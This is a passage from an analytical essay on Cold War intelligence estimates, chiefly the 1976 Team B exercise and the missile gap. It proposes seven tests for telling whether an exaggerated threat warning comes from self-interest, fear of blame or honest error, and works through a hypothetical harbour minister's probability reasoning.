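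William Colby, who ran the CIA and oversaw the other intelligence agencies, resisted. With the unanimous support of the agencies' heads, he suggested that the board first examine an estimate the agencies were already preparing. The board found weaknesses in it and asked again in April 1976. By then George Bush had replaced Colby, and Bush agreed.

Some of the board's members had a political aim besides better estimates. Garthoff writes that they were helping to organise what became the Committee on the Present Danger. Its organisers wanted the government to give up détente, the policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which had produced a cap on missile launchers in 1972. A more alarming official estimate would have helped their case.

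Board members helped choose three teams. One studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles and another Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft. The third, which is usually the one people mean by Team B, studied Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led it. The other full members were two retired generals, a professor and an analyst from RAND. Its five advisers included Paul Nitze, a former senior defence official, and Paul Wolfowitz, who then worked at the government's arms control agency and was later deputy defence secretary during the Iraq war.

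Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) openly states the team's instructions. The team was to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the intelligence agencies thought. If so, it was to explain why the agencies had gone wrong. Nobody asked it whether an equally good case could be made that Soviet aims were less threatening. Its sponsors had deliberately chosen people "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat".

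The minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) record that on 18 August the members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the official estimate was built on unwarranted assumptions, such as the idea that the Soviet military effort was basically defensive. Their library of documents would not be ready until the following Monday, although some members may have known the estimates from earlier work. A week later Pipes said that if the team reached a different view of the threat, it should make "as strong a case as possible" for that view.

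### What Team B claimed

Team B thought the estimates' worst fault was mirror-imaging, or assuming that an adversary thinks as you would in its place. Most Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the agencies supposed that Soviet leaders did too. On this view, which strategists call mutual assured destruction, each side needs only enough weapons to destroy the other after being attacked, and then neither will start a war.

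According to Team B, Soviet leaders were "first and foremost offensively rather than defensively minded", sought "global Soviet hegemony", and had apparently concluded that a nuclear war "could be fought and won". The team argued that they had been cautious so far because they were weaker, and would take more risks as they grew stronger. It thought the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983.

Team B blamed the agencies' method for this misunderstanding. Satellites and listening posts supplied plenty of facts about Soviet weapons, and analysts wrote at length about each missile. Team B argued that they neglected what Soviet officers and leaders wrote about war, because those writings are harder to interpret. It said analysts also studied each weapon separately, so they could dismiss each one as indecisive and overlook the weapons' combined significance.

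The team also accused the agencies of something close to threat deflation. It thought the analysts who wrote the estimates sometimes played down the Soviet build-up because an alarming estimate would complicate détente and SALT. The team believed these analysts knew what policymakers hoped to hear and had leaned towards it, probably without being told to. Some members also suspected that civilian agencies toned down the judgments of their military rivals.

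Team B's best example of political influence was missile defence. In 1967 the agencies wrote that cost would make it hard for Soviet leaders to expand their defences. Over the next five years this argument faded from the estimates, while the United States was debating its own missile defences and negotiating a treaty to limit both countries' systems. Team B saw no new evidence to explain the change and called this a "strong circumstantial case" for political influence. But removing the cost argument made a large Soviet system look more likely, which weakens the charge.

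The team then argued, in ten papers on specific subjects, that the agencies had taken Soviet programmes too lightly. It thought, for example, that shelters and evacuation might eventually limit Soviet deaths in a nuclear war to a level Soviet leaders would accept.

### The Senate committee's verdict

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence judged the procedure without deciding who was right about the Soviet Union. It thought asking outsiders to criticise the estimates had been legitimate and overdue. The two technical teams had argued productively with the agencies' analysts. The team on Soviet objectives had offered some useful criticism, but its sponsors had set it up so that the outcome was "predetermined". The team had also spent much of its time attacking old estimates when it was supposed to write alternatives to parts of the new one.

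The committee also criticised the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents, and for producing an estimate that said too little about Soviet objectives to be useful. The official side included military as well as civilian analysts, so the agencies were not the "doves" that the exercise made them out to be.

Senator Gary Hart, a Democrat, went further in a separate statement, calling the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to darken the official view of the Soviet threat. He concluded from the board's letters that some members called the estimates deficient simply because they disliked the conclusions. He saw no need for a special team to encourage dissent because agencies could already record it and the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than the CIA or the State Department. He also pointed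 out that the estimate could affect tens of billions of dollars in defence spending.

Hart's evidence about the board's intentions is stronger than his claim that the exercise compromised the estimate. A newspaper reported that Team B had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees", but the committee found this false. Garthoff, who is very critical of Team B, thinks it made some of the CIA's wording more cautious and encouraged military officers who already agreed with it, but didn't change the estimates much. In December 1976 the military services dissented, saying that the Soviet Union was working towards "a dominant position in the world". The State Department dissented in the other direction.

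Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat, was one of two senators who defended Team B. He thought it reasonable to choose people who disagreed with the official estimators, because the team's purpose was to discover why earlier estimates had misled their readers. He wrote that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the missile gap. He expected any panel to face accusations of bias from people who disliked its findings. He thought the fair test was which side had better predicted and explained recent events, and that the agencies had failed it for a dozen years.

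Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, objected that the committee could not judge the quality of two estimates while refusing to ask which was accurate. He said the agencies had first predicted that the Soviet Union would not match American missile numbers, then that it would not exceed them by much, and then that it would not seek a decisive lead. Dissenters got only small footnotes. He also thought that experts develop a stake in positions they have defended for years, and that they hedge their analyses so they can point to a paragraph that fits whatever happens.

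### What can a hand-picked panel show?

Moynihan was right that doubters are good at finding mistakes, but their verdict on the whole question tells a listener little if everyone knew it in advance. Suppose the harbour minister faces 100 situations like the present one, and the neighbour is really preparing to lay mines in 20 of them. The minister can ask one of two panels:

| | Even-handed panel | Panel chosen for pessimism |
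|---|---|---|
| Reports a threat when there is one | 16 of 20 times | 20 of 20 times |
| Reports a threat when there is none | 16 of 80 times | 76 of 80 times |
| Chance of mining after a report of a threat | 16 of 32, or 50 percent | 20 of 96, or 21 percent |

If the even-handed panel reports a threat, the minister should raise the estimated chance of mining from 20 to 50 percent. The same report from the pessimists should hardly change that estimate. A report of no threat from the pessimists would be much more informative, because they make only four in this example, and the harbour is safe every time.

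A biased panel can still produce a good argument. The CIA's economists, as rivals of the Air Force, had a motive to find fault with its count of Bison bombers, but anyone could check the numbers on the planes' tails. The minister should therefore read the pessimists' evidence but give little weight to their vote.

The example of 1962 also shows a danger in choosing analysts because they were right about the last mistake. Those who had doubted the missile gap could have explained well why the earlier forecasts were too high. But if the government had then asked them how many missiles the Soviet Union would build next, their estimate might well have been too low, because a large build-up was about to begin.

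Team B also came when the agencies were already changing their minds. By 1969 they accepted that the Soviet Union wanted at least rough parity with the United States, and in 1975 they asked whether it wanted superiority. Team B conceded that the agencies had "taken a more realistic view" over the previous two years. The SALT agreement had also capped the number of launchers, the figure the agencies had got most wrong.

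According to Garthoff, a CIA review finished in 1989 found that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. The agencies expected 10 of 17 new or improved weapons too early and only one too late. Nobody could have known this in 1976, but it suggests that the estimates were too high on this important subject, while Team B was asked to look for ways they were too low.

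### How the warnings turned out

Garthoff checked Team B's specific claims and found that "virtually all" of its criticisms were wrong. He was not a neutral judge, since he had worked on the estimates in the late 1950s and later took part in the SALT negotiations. But many of the claims are about whether the Soviet Union built particular weapons, which leaves less room for opinion.

| Subject | What Team B warned of | What happened |
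|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-16 mobile ICBM | A continuing programme, larger than the agencies expected | None deployed |
| SS-20, a shorter-range missile | Quick conversion into ICBMs | None converted |
| Finding submarines without using sound | Possible success, perhaps with some equipment already in use | No such threat arose |
| Missile defence | A mobile system | None deployed |
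| Military spending | No restraint from civilian needs | Growth of about 2 percent a year after 1976, with almost none in weapons purchases |

The official estimates were also wrong about spending. They put annual growth at 4 to 5 percent until CIA analysts corrected the figure in 1982.

Team B's argument about submarines was flawed even without the benefit of later evidence. American missile submarines were hard to find, and the Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways to detect them other than by sound. No working system had appeared. Team B found this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that some systems might already be in service. Air Force analysts had reasoned similarly in 1958, when they took a pause in Soviet missile tests as a sign that the missile was ready. If failing to find a weapon counts as evidence for it, just as finding it would, the search can't test whether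 the weapon exists. But Team B also asked for a review by scientists with no stake in the answer, which was a sensible way to settle the matter.

The CIA and Team B disagreed about the Backfire bomber's purpose as well as its numbers. The CIA thought the Soviet Union had built it to attack Europe and China. Team B argued that it could reach the United States if refuelled in the air. It pointed out that the American FB-111 had a shorter range than even the lowest estimate for the Backfire, yet American planners counted on refuelling it to attack the Soviet Union. Team B admitted that the Soviet Union had few tankers, had practised little refuelling, and kept its Backfires at bases suited to European targets. The Soviet air force later used the Backfire as the CIA had expected. Team B had inferred Soviet plans for the bomber from American practice, which was the same mistake it found in others.

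#### Missile accuracy

The accuracy of Soviet missiles mattered because American Minuteman ICBMs were in strong underground silos, which a warhead could destroy only by exploding very close to them. If the Soviet missiles became accurate enough, a surprise attack might destroy most of the Minuteman force.

The outside team on accuracy told a joint meeting in September 1976 that Soviet guidance instruments were better than the agencies thought. According to the CIA minutes, the team also said there were no data on the guidance systems of the two most important new missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. The agencies had underestimated Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s, so the team had some reason to suspect that they were still underestimating it. But the team overestimated the accuracy of both missiles.

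The agencies soon made the same mistake. After Soviet tests in late 1977 and early 1978 went better than expected, they concluded that the Minuteman force would be vulnerable by 1980 or 1981. By 1983 they had found that they were overrating Soviet missiles, and they later moved the date to the early 1990s. Garthoff attributes their error to the tests, not Team B. The Senate committee had praised the technical teams for a real exchange of views with the agencies, but this could not make up for missing data.

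Even a correct warning about Soviet missile accuracy would not have shown that the Soviet Union could win a war. The United States also had bombers and missile submarines, which it kept partly in case its ICBMs became vulnerable. The agencies had made this point in 1973, and a presidential commission repeated it in 1983.

#### Soviet aims

Claims about Soviet aims are harder to check than claims about bombers. Garthoff has found no evidence that Soviet leaders ever believed they could gain enough superiority to win a nuclear war, but he concedes that historians still can't fully settle the question. The Soviet Union was not close to such superiority in 1980, when it had about 6,000 strategic warheads and the United States had about 9,200.

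Team B's forecast fitted later events badly. It expected Soviet leaders to become bolder and the danger to peak between 1980 and 1983. Instead, in 1981 Soviet intelligence began an unusual worldwide alert for signs of an American surprise attack, and its alarm was greatest in late 1983. Ten years after Team B's report, Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing drastic disarmament.

The best evidence for Team B is the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which fitted its warning that a stronger Soviet Union would take more risks. But Afghanistan was a weak neighbour where the United States had little at stake. Team B had warned of direct military challenges to vital Western interests, and none came in the next ten years.

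Team B's claims about how Soviet officers planned to fight were better supported. The official estimate of 1976 also judged that the Soviet Union wanted to come out of a nuclear war in a better position than the United States. This aim does not mean that Soviet leaders expected to win a nuclear war or wanted to start one. Fear of war can lead a government to build shelters and to plan to strike first if an attack seems certain.

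### Was the criticism of the estimates fair?

The intelligence agencies' central staff drafted a review in February, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977). The reviewers reread the estimates written since 1960 and upheld the charge of mirror-imaging. Under Khrushchev, Soviet leaders had considered something like assured destruction, but they dropped it in the mid-1960s. The agencies had Soviet writings that showed this, but they did not study them closely enough and kept expecting Soviet leaders to be content with rough parity. This admission is more credible because the reviewers belonged to the organisation they were criticising.

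The reviewers were much less impressed by Team B's own account of Soviet aims, which they called "asserted, not documented". Sponsors had hoped that a team of scholars would build a well-supported alternative from the same evidence. The reviewers thought Team B had scored debating points against the estimates and offered few references for its own view.

The reviewers also rejected the charge of political bias. They thought the estimators of the 1960s had wrongly concluded that the Soviet build-up would soon end, based on how long the building programmes had been running, how soon the missiles would be out of date, and what else the Soviet forces needed. This is plausible, and it would explain why the Air Force's forecast was also too low. But the reviewers were defending their colleagues here, so their judgment is weaker evidence on this point than on mirror-imaging.

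Another explanation came from a participant in the September 1976 joint meeting, whose name is redacted, who said that underestimates and overestimates followed each other in cycles, partly because of political pressure. This is close to Tetlock and Mellers's idea of accountability ping-pong. The missile figures fit it, since the low forecasts began soon after the missile gap had embarrassed the agencies. But without evidence that estimators in 1964 feared another false alarm, the pattern may come from a series of unrelated mistakes.

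In at least one case Team B treated its opponents' work unfairly. It quoted a CIA paper of June 1973 as saying that the Soviet Union's main effort was to ensure its forces could survive an American attack and strike back. It then complained that the CIA had ignored the possibility that the Soviets might use these weapons offensively, and had ruled out nuclear war altogether. Garthoff reprints the summary of what is almost certainly the same paper. There, the sentence after the quoted one begins by saying that Soviet planners prepared for the possibility that deterrence might fail. The paper then discusses a pre-emptive Soviet attack and explains why one was unlikely. Team B could have disputed that explanation, but it did not tell its readers that the paper gave one.

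### Did the members believe it?

The minutes of Team B's meetings contain no sign that its members doubted their main conclusion. They did disagree about details, which people inventing a threat would have little reason to do. General Daniel Graham said that Soviet forces were built to fight a war and that deterrence was a side benefit. General John Vogt thought Soviet leaders would prefer to avoid war and wanted forces so strong that the United States would hesitate to use its own. Jasper Welch, a serving Air Force general who advised the team, warned his colleagues that they too might be mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as they did.

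Sincere people can still exaggerate a threat by selecting their evidence. When the team discussed Soviet tests of anti-satellite weapons, Pipes suggested dropping the subject if the members saw no threat in it. Graham disagreed, and the subject stayed in. If a team follows Pipes's rule, each chapter may be honest but the report may still overstate the threat, because it leaves out harmless programmes. Graham also told colleagues that the United States had a better economy, technology and morale, but the report largely left out American strengths, which the team considered outside its task.

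Fear of blame explains little of this. Most members were outsiders in temporary jobs, and no later inquiry was likely to hold them responsible for a Soviet attack. They had more to gain from influencing policy. At a meeting on 2 December 1976, they discussed publicizing their conclusions by declassifying the report or writing articles without secret material. Wolfowitz worried that selective leaks would distort the report and discredit the team. Details reached the newspapers before the end of the month, and the Senate committee never found out who had leaked them. Wallop called it "pure innuendo" to suggest that Team B had benefited.

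Team B inflated the Soviet threat under Benjamin Friedman's definition, which disregards intention. The team seems to have believed what it wrote, so the charge of exaggerating for gain is stronger against the board members who wanted a harder policy and helped choose the team. But they too may have sincerely feared the Soviet Union and expected an independent panel to prove them right.

Team B told its official readers that its members had been selected for their sombre views, so those readers could allow for that. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B*, an approving 2025 reprint of excerpts, replaces that explanation with an ellipsis but keeps the next sentence, in which the team says it tried to look at the evidence objectively.

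## What evidence can tell the two motives apart?

Seven tests can make either gain or fear of blame look like the more likely motive for an exaggerated warning, though no single piece of evidence will show which it was. The tests suggest that Team B's members believed what they wrote, and that the Air Force resisted evidence of a small Soviet missile force for longer than the other agencies did. They do not clearly show which motive explains the missile gap, because the State Department also made high estimates and had no missiles to buy.

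The planner and the watch officer sent identical memos, so reading them more closely won't help the minister. The minister needs evidence that one motive would produce more often than the other. Suppose gain and fear of blame seem equally likely at first, and 8 in 10 officials who exaggerate for gain ask for money, compared with 4 in 10 who exaggerate from fear. If the memo's author asks for money, the chance that the motive is gain rises from 50 to 67 percent. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to 80 percent. But if both pieces of evidence have the same cause, such as a firm belief in the threat, the second adds very little.

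### What each motive would lead us to see

| Test | Gain | Fear of blame | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do errors follow who benefits, among agencies with the same data? | Each agency errs in the direction that helps its own programmes | Agencies that would take the blame for a miss err high, whatever they could gain | Agencies share the error, or differ because of their methods and assumptions |
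| 2. Is the alarm selective? | Alarm about dangers the speaker can sell a remedy for, silence about others | Alarm about anything that could lead to an inquiry into the speaker | Some dangers too high, others too low |
| 3. Is the warning confident, and does it come with a remedy? | Confident, with a request for money or a policy | Hedged, with no request | As confident as the speaker feels, with or without a request |
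| 4. Do private estimates match public ones? | Private estimates are lower | Both are high wherever an inquiry might look | They match |
| 5. What happens when contrary evidence arrives? | The speaker explains it away or finds a new threat with the same remedy | The speaker keeps warning until someone else takes responsibility | The speaker changes the estimate, perhaps slowly |
| 6. Does the warning change when penalties or budgets change? | It follows budgets and votes | It rises after a punished miss and falls after a punished false alarm | It follows the evidence |
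| 7. Did the speaker hold the view before having the stake? | The view arrives with the stake | The caution arrives with responsibility for warning | The view is older than either |

Some of these tests are based on published work. The comparison of private and public estimates comes from research on stock analysts, which also raises the question of what people believed before they had a stake. Kaufmann's four signs of threat inflation include a lower standard of proof for alarming evidence, which is part of the fifth test. Benjamin Friedman's theory in the Cato Institute chapter predicts that errors will follow budgets and that agencies will promote some threats and ignore others. The study of credit ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act examined whether warnings changed after penalties changed, though it was not about threat inflation.

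The third test is inferred from what the planner and the watch officer each need from a memo. Most of the column on fear of blame is also inferred, from the formula for the warning threshold, because the published tests mainly compare self-interest with sincere error.

### How the tests can mislead

Agencies can make errors that benefit them without meaning to. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 men, while the latest American estimate was 4,325,000. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, ordered a review. According to Garthoff, each American service then estimated the manpower of its Soviet counterpart, and their combined total was even higher than the earlier estimate. When the CIA asked for detailed justification, the services often had none, and the Air Force and Navy were found to have greatly overstated their figures. All the services eventually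 agreed that Khrushchev's figure was roughly right. Self-interest could explain the overstatements, but so could ignorance, because the Air Force had spent its time counting aircraft and the Navy counting ships, and neither knew much about Soviet manpower.

Selective alarm is a better sign that an agency is seeking gain, since agencies rarely promote a threat that would force them to change how they work. Friedman's example is the FBI, whose reluctance to chase drug criminals is the reason the United States has a separate drug enforcement agency. But fear of blame can also make people selective. The security expert Schneier (2013), in *It's Smart Politics to Exaggerate Terrorist Threats*, argues that voters punish officials more for failing to stop a repeat of the last attack than for failing to foresee a new kind. An official who fears those voters will keep warning about attacks like the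 last one.

Worst-case claims on a series of unrelated questions can show that someone is biased, but not whether the cause is gain or fear of blame. Kaufmann treats such claims as a sign of threat inflation because a disinterested analyst would seldom make them. But a watch officer who warned of mines, sabotage and storms for fear of being blamed would make them too.

Someone who sincerely expects mines will ask for minesweepers, so a confident warning that comes with a request for money may look suspicious but doesn't prove that the motive is money. Confidence that there is no danger can raise the same suspicion. Official estimates gave the Soviet Union little chance of finding American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Estimates usually hedged about dates so far ahead, and Team B thought this firmness might make readers wonder whether the agencies wanted to protect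 the American submarine missile programme. The threat never arose, so the agencies were right to be firm, and good evidence may explain their confidence.

#### Two audiences

The test that compares private with public estimates is the best developed of the seven. A stock analyst at a bank usually publishes both a recommendation to buy or sell a company's shares and a forecast of its earnings. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, reasoned that analysts who were sincerely too optimistic would be optimistic in both. Analysts who wanted to please the company's managers or persuade small investors to buy would make very favorable recommendations but less optimistic forecasts.

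Analysts whose own bank did business with the company fitted the second description. According to a summary by the CFA Institute (2014), they made more positive recommendations than other analysts but issued at least as many negative earnings forecasts, and they were slower to downgrade a share. Analysts were more likely to distort their advice if they faced pressure from the bank's investment business or had distorted their advice before. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) describes a similar tension between the recommendations analysts publish and what they tell fund managers through personal contacts.

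The method works because the two audiences want different things from the analyst. A secret intelligence estimate doesn't count as private for this purpose if its readers also decide the agency's budget. The method also won't easily reveal fear of blame, because a watch officer who expects an inquiry will write the alarming view in every document investigators might read.

Speakers can also mislead the public without contradicting their private beliefs. An unnamed Bush administration official told ABC News that "we were not lying" about Iraqi weapons and that "it was just a matter of emphasis". If so, each public claim might have matched a private belief while the claims together gave a false impression.

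#### Changes over time

People may reject contrary evidence to protect either a budget or a sincere belief. In 1958 the head of Air Force intelligence wrote that the Soviet Union would accept limits on its weapons only to further its "drive for world domination", a view that made even a Soviet concession part of the threat.

A better way to separate gain from fear of blame is to see whether the warnings stop when somebody else takes responsibility. Suppose an admiral signs an order declaring the harbour safe. A watch officer who warned to avoid blame can now stop, because any blame will fall on the admiral. A planner who warned in order to get minesweepers still wants them, and may claim that another harbour is in danger.

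A change in penalties gives strong evidence only if little else changes at the same time. After a surprise attack, officials see their predecessors lose their jobs, but they also learn that the enemy is willing to attack, so even an analyst with no fear of blame would have reason to warn more often. Budget changes are also hard to interpret. Friedman notes that members of Congress become more willing to dispute one another's claims about threats when the defence budget falls. An agency short of money may exaggerate more but also meet more resistance, so the number of alarming reports that reach the public could rise or fall.

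Earlier statements can be just as hard to interpret, because people may change their minds in response to events, and someone whose view never changes may have been hired for that view. In 2002 Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, published a book that persuaded many moderates and liberals to support an invasion of Iraq. In it he argued that the threat of retaliation would not reliably restrain Saddam Hussein. Kaufmann notes that in 1999 Pollack and two colleagues had written that there was no better alternative to containing Iraq. Pollack's new view followed the attacks of 11 September, and Kaufmann identifies no new stake that would explain it.

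### The tests on the missile gap and Team B

| Test | Missile gap | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who benefits | Mixed | Mixed |
| 2. Selective alarm | Mixed | Clear pattern, but the assignment could explain it |
| 3. Confidence and remedy | Clear for the Air Force | Mixed |
| 4. Private and public views | Impossible to run properly | Clear: they matched |
| 5. Contrary evidence | Clear for Air Force intelligence from September 1961 | Mixed |
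| 6. Changed penalties or budgets | Impossible to run properly | Impossible to run |
| 7. Earlier views | Impossible for the Air Force, informative for the State Department | Clear: the views came first |

#### The missile gap

The Air Force had a direct interest in how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*, an article from early in Kennedy's presidency, explains that the Air Force's supporters wanted a force that could destroy the enemy's military as well as its cities. Such a force would need more missiles as the enemy built more. At two American missiles per Soviet launcher, for example, 50 launchers would require 100 missiles and 200 launchers would require 400. A force meant only to destroy cities in retaliation would not have to grow with the Soviet arsenal. From August 1960, the services' estimates of Soviet missiles matched their interests, with the Air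 Force's high and the Army's and Navy's low.

The State Department's high estimates don't fit this pattern, and its intelligence bureau had leaned towards alarm well before the debate over missiles. In April 1950 the CIA judged that having 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. Garthoff reports that the State Department's bureau dissented, along with all the military intelligence offices, and that the CIA dropped the judgment under pressure two months later. The bureau had no weapons to buy then either. A pessimistic view of Soviet aims, or a habit of caution, explains its record better than a budget motive does. Its officials may also have feared blame for missing a threat, but we can't tell that from high estimates alone.

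The agencies also overestimated the Soviet ICBM force but underestimated the medium-range force, which they had expected to stop at 250 launchers and which reached 709. If fear of blame had driven both forecasts, the agencies would probably have overestimated both. The Air Force also had no obvious reason to want a low medium-range figure, because those missiles threatened American bombers based overseas. Garthoff blames mirror-imaging. American analysts cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean, and they assumed that Soviet planners did too.

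The third test gives a clearer result. Air Force generals such as Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, said publicly that the Soviet Union could destroy the American forces meant to strike back. According to Parkinson and Potter, the generals also often challenged President Eisenhower's defence policy. Sherman Kent was much less certain. In the briefing note for Dulles, he called it an "unpleasant fact" that nobody knew precisely how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. The generals' confidence is consistent with wanting more weapons, but officers who truly expected an attack would have sounded much the same.

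Comparing public and private estimates would help here. The Air Force was as alarming in its available secret estimates as in public. In August 1960 it alone objected to the conclusion that none of the disasters the agencies had considered was imminent. In December it warned that the country was entering "a very critical twenty-four month period". This makes deliberate lying less likely, but the Air Force could hope to influence defence policy through the secret estimates too, so it had little reason to be more candid in them. Better evidence would be letters or diaries in which a high number could not have helped the service.

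Kennedy's private recording has a different weakness. He made it after learning that there had been no gap, so it can't show what he believed during the 1960 campaign. In the extract that the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library played for its panel, he also suggests that the Eisenhower administration had helped spread the idea of a gap, which was convenient for him to believe.

In *Of myths and missiles*, Day suggests another way to test Kennedy's motives, which is to compare his speeches before and after an intelligence briefing and see whether he toned down his claims about the gap. The result would be informative only if the briefing gave him a strong reason to change his mind. Day points out that the agencies had no definitive proof until late 1961 that the unexplored parts of Siberia weren't full of missiles.

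By September 1961 the evidence against the high forecasts was strong. A panel of outside experts concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 launching pads ready for use and that the agencies should sharply downgrade the threat. The panel included an Air Force general and the vice president of RAND, which the Air Force funded. Later that month Air Force intelligence dissented from the lower estimate. Money can't be the whole explanation, because people with ties to the same service reacted differently. Air Force intelligence also had years of its own high forecasts to defend.

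Changes in budgets or penalties don't provide a fair test of motives in the missile gap case. The Senate's hostile questioning of Dulles in January 1960 came while the agencies were also reconsidering their evidence, so either could explain a change in their estimates. The Air Force wanted weapons throughout, so its earlier estimates can't serve as a comparison free of that interest. In most of the relevant estimates over the next thirty years, it again dissented, arguing that Moscow sought decisive superiority. A claim repeated for so long wasn't timed to win any one budget. The Air Force may have sincerely believed it, but the claim would also have helped it get money, which it always wanted.

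#### Team B

Team B's motives are easier to judge because its minutes survive and records show how its sponsors chose the members. The members said much the same in their meetings as in their report, and they held their pessimistic views before they were invited. Both facts count against the idea that they made up a threat for gain.

Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, briefed the team and was equally consistent. In December 1976 his office wrote a secret dissent that questioned whether the official estimate gave "an adequate basis for averting global conflict". Keegan soon retired and made a similarly alarming statement in public. His message stayed the same after retirement weakened his stake in the Air Force's budget, which suggests that he believed it.

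Team B's warnings were selective. Garthoff finds that whenever the team wrongly corrected the estimates, it made the threat look larger. Unrelated mistakes would have gone in both directions. But the team's assignment was to look for understatement, and one wrong belief about Soviet aims could have distorted its work on every subject. The team also reported some reassuring facts. It listed the limits of the Soviet anti-satellite weapon, which needed a separate launch for each target, and admitted that estimates in the 1960s had tended to predict new medium-range missiles too early.

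The members were more confident than their working conditions justified. They wrote that their twelve weeks "clearly was insufficient" and that their report had flaws, but they were still confident in its criticisms. However, they presented their recommendations as a way to improve future estimates and did not ask for a particular weapon. Some of the sponsors did have a policy to promote, because they wanted the government to give up détente.

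Team B also found ways to discount reassuring evidence. Official analysts took the 1972 US-Soviet treaty limiting missile defences as a sign that Soviet leaders had become dissatisfied with the defences they could build. Team B replied that the treaty might instead show Soviet respect for American defences, which was a reasonable possibility. But the team had also argued that the lack of any known Soviet system for finding submarines might mean that one was already in use. Team B was a temporary panel, so there is no record of how it would have responded to the evidence of the 1980s or to a change in its rewards.

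Comparing the team with the agencies gives a mixed result. In 1976 the military services took a more alarming view than the State Department, as their budgets would suggest. But the State Department had been on the high side in 1960, though it had no more to gain then than in 1976, so budgets alone can't explain its position.

Later estimates can't serve as independent support for Team B either. Some said the Soviets aimed to be able to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war", but according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Team B had influenced those estimates. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which defends the team, also credits it with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat. Garthoff thinks the effect was small. The more the team influenced later estimates, the less their agreement with it counts as evidence that it was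 right.

### How institutions select sincere believers

Sponsors can get an alarming report without anyone lying, by hiring people who already believe in the threat. Suppose a country has 100 naval analysts, and 20 of them sincerely believe that mines are its greatest danger. The navy's mine warfare office hires those 20. They would give the same warning in private as in public, and would have given it before taking the job. The minister hears only from these 20 experts, who all agree, and not from the other 80.

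In an earlier version of their paper on stock analysts, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) call a related idea the selection hypothesis. Analysts may choose to cover shares they already like, so their optimism is mistaken but sincere. Friedman makes a similar point about defence experts. People who choose a career studying weapons are more likely than others to think weapons are useful, just as scholars of international development tend to believe in foreign aid.

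Funding and ambition then strengthen the pattern. Analysts funded by the government tend to answer only the questions their sponsors ask, and those who hope for a post in a future administration stay close to their party leaders' views. Even experts who want no such post get fewer invitations to testify or appear on television if they find that the country is safe. Friedman calls the result selective speech, which is "not necessarily dishonesty".

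Punishing missed threats can also select for people who overwarn. If the navy dismisses a watch officer after every miss and keeps those who raise false alarms, most of the officers who remain will have low thresholds for warning. They may think of themselves as careful and feel no fear of blame.

The minister should therefore ask not only whether experts are sincere, but also who hired them, whether anyone with a different view applied, and what happened to colleagues who changed their minds. Team B's report was open about the team's hiring. The Air Force is a harder case because its intelligence office defended the high missile forecasts for years, but an Air Force colonel headed the committee that made the office hand over its list of suspected launching sites.

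### When the same warning brings gain and avoids blame

Schneier's essay shows how both motives can lead a politician to give the same warning. In its example, one politician preaches fear of terrorism and calls for strict security, while another says that the risk is small and people should get on with their lives. If ten years pass without an attack, the first takes credit for keeping the country safe. If an attack comes, the second politician's career is over. The alarmist gains in one case and avoids blame in the other, so nobody can tell which motive produced the warning. Companies that sell security equipment also lobby for its purchase, which gives politicians a third reason to warn.

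Several of the tests would point to the wrong motive when a politician fears blame. Such a politician also wants to do something visible, so a warning may come with an expensive remedy even if the politician gains no money from it. Schneier compares a high-tech intelligence centre, which makes the front page, with extra Arabic translators, whom nobody sees in a secret budget. Fear of blame can also keep a measure in place after the reason for it has weakened. American officials twice tried to let passengers carry small blades on aeroplanes again, and politicians stopped them both times. From outside, this could look like an agency protecting its programme, although the agency had asked for the change. Schneier argues from examples and doesn't measure how often each motive operates.

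Motives are hardest to identify in people whose job is to warn. Friedman thinks that American leaders routinely mislead the public about threats, but concedes that listeners may struggle to tell a prudent warning from an inflated one, above all when it comes from such people. Lin (2012) adds that many intelligence analysts feel obliged to present the worst case so that policymakers know how much harm the country could suffer. Such an analyst may write a worst-case paper without seeking gain, fearing blame or making a mistake.

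Several of the tests also can't be used on a watch officer, because there is nothing to compare. The officer's reports are all warnings, and the officer has been responsible for them since starting the job and always faces a penalty for missing a threat. The minister could learn more by moving the officer to a post with no duty to warn and then asking about the harbour again.

Most listeners can't arrange that, and the papers that would help them usually stay secret for decades. The CIA did not release Kent's February 1961 note until 2005, and Parkinson and Potter's history of the missile gap stayed secret until 2011. In August 1960 an official with access to the secret estimate could see from its dissenting footnotes which agency disagreed with which, while newspaper readers had to rely on leaks and speeches.

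## How far should a listener discount a warning from an interested source?

A listener should discount a warning according to how often its source warns when there is no danger. Knowing the source's motive helps the listener estimate how often this happens, but not whether a particular warning is true.

Some people call a claim false because the speaker would gain from it, which is a form of ad hominem argument. The fleet planner wants minesweepers whether or not the neighbour is loading mines, so wanting them is no evidence that the harbour is safe. CIA and Air Force officials came close to this mistake in 1960 over the Army and Navy's low missile forecasts, which proved the most accurate. Other people ignore motive altogether. Donald Rumsfeld's special office did something like this before the Iraq war when it took an exile group's defectors seriously, though the group hoped to benefit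 from Saddam Hussein's fall.

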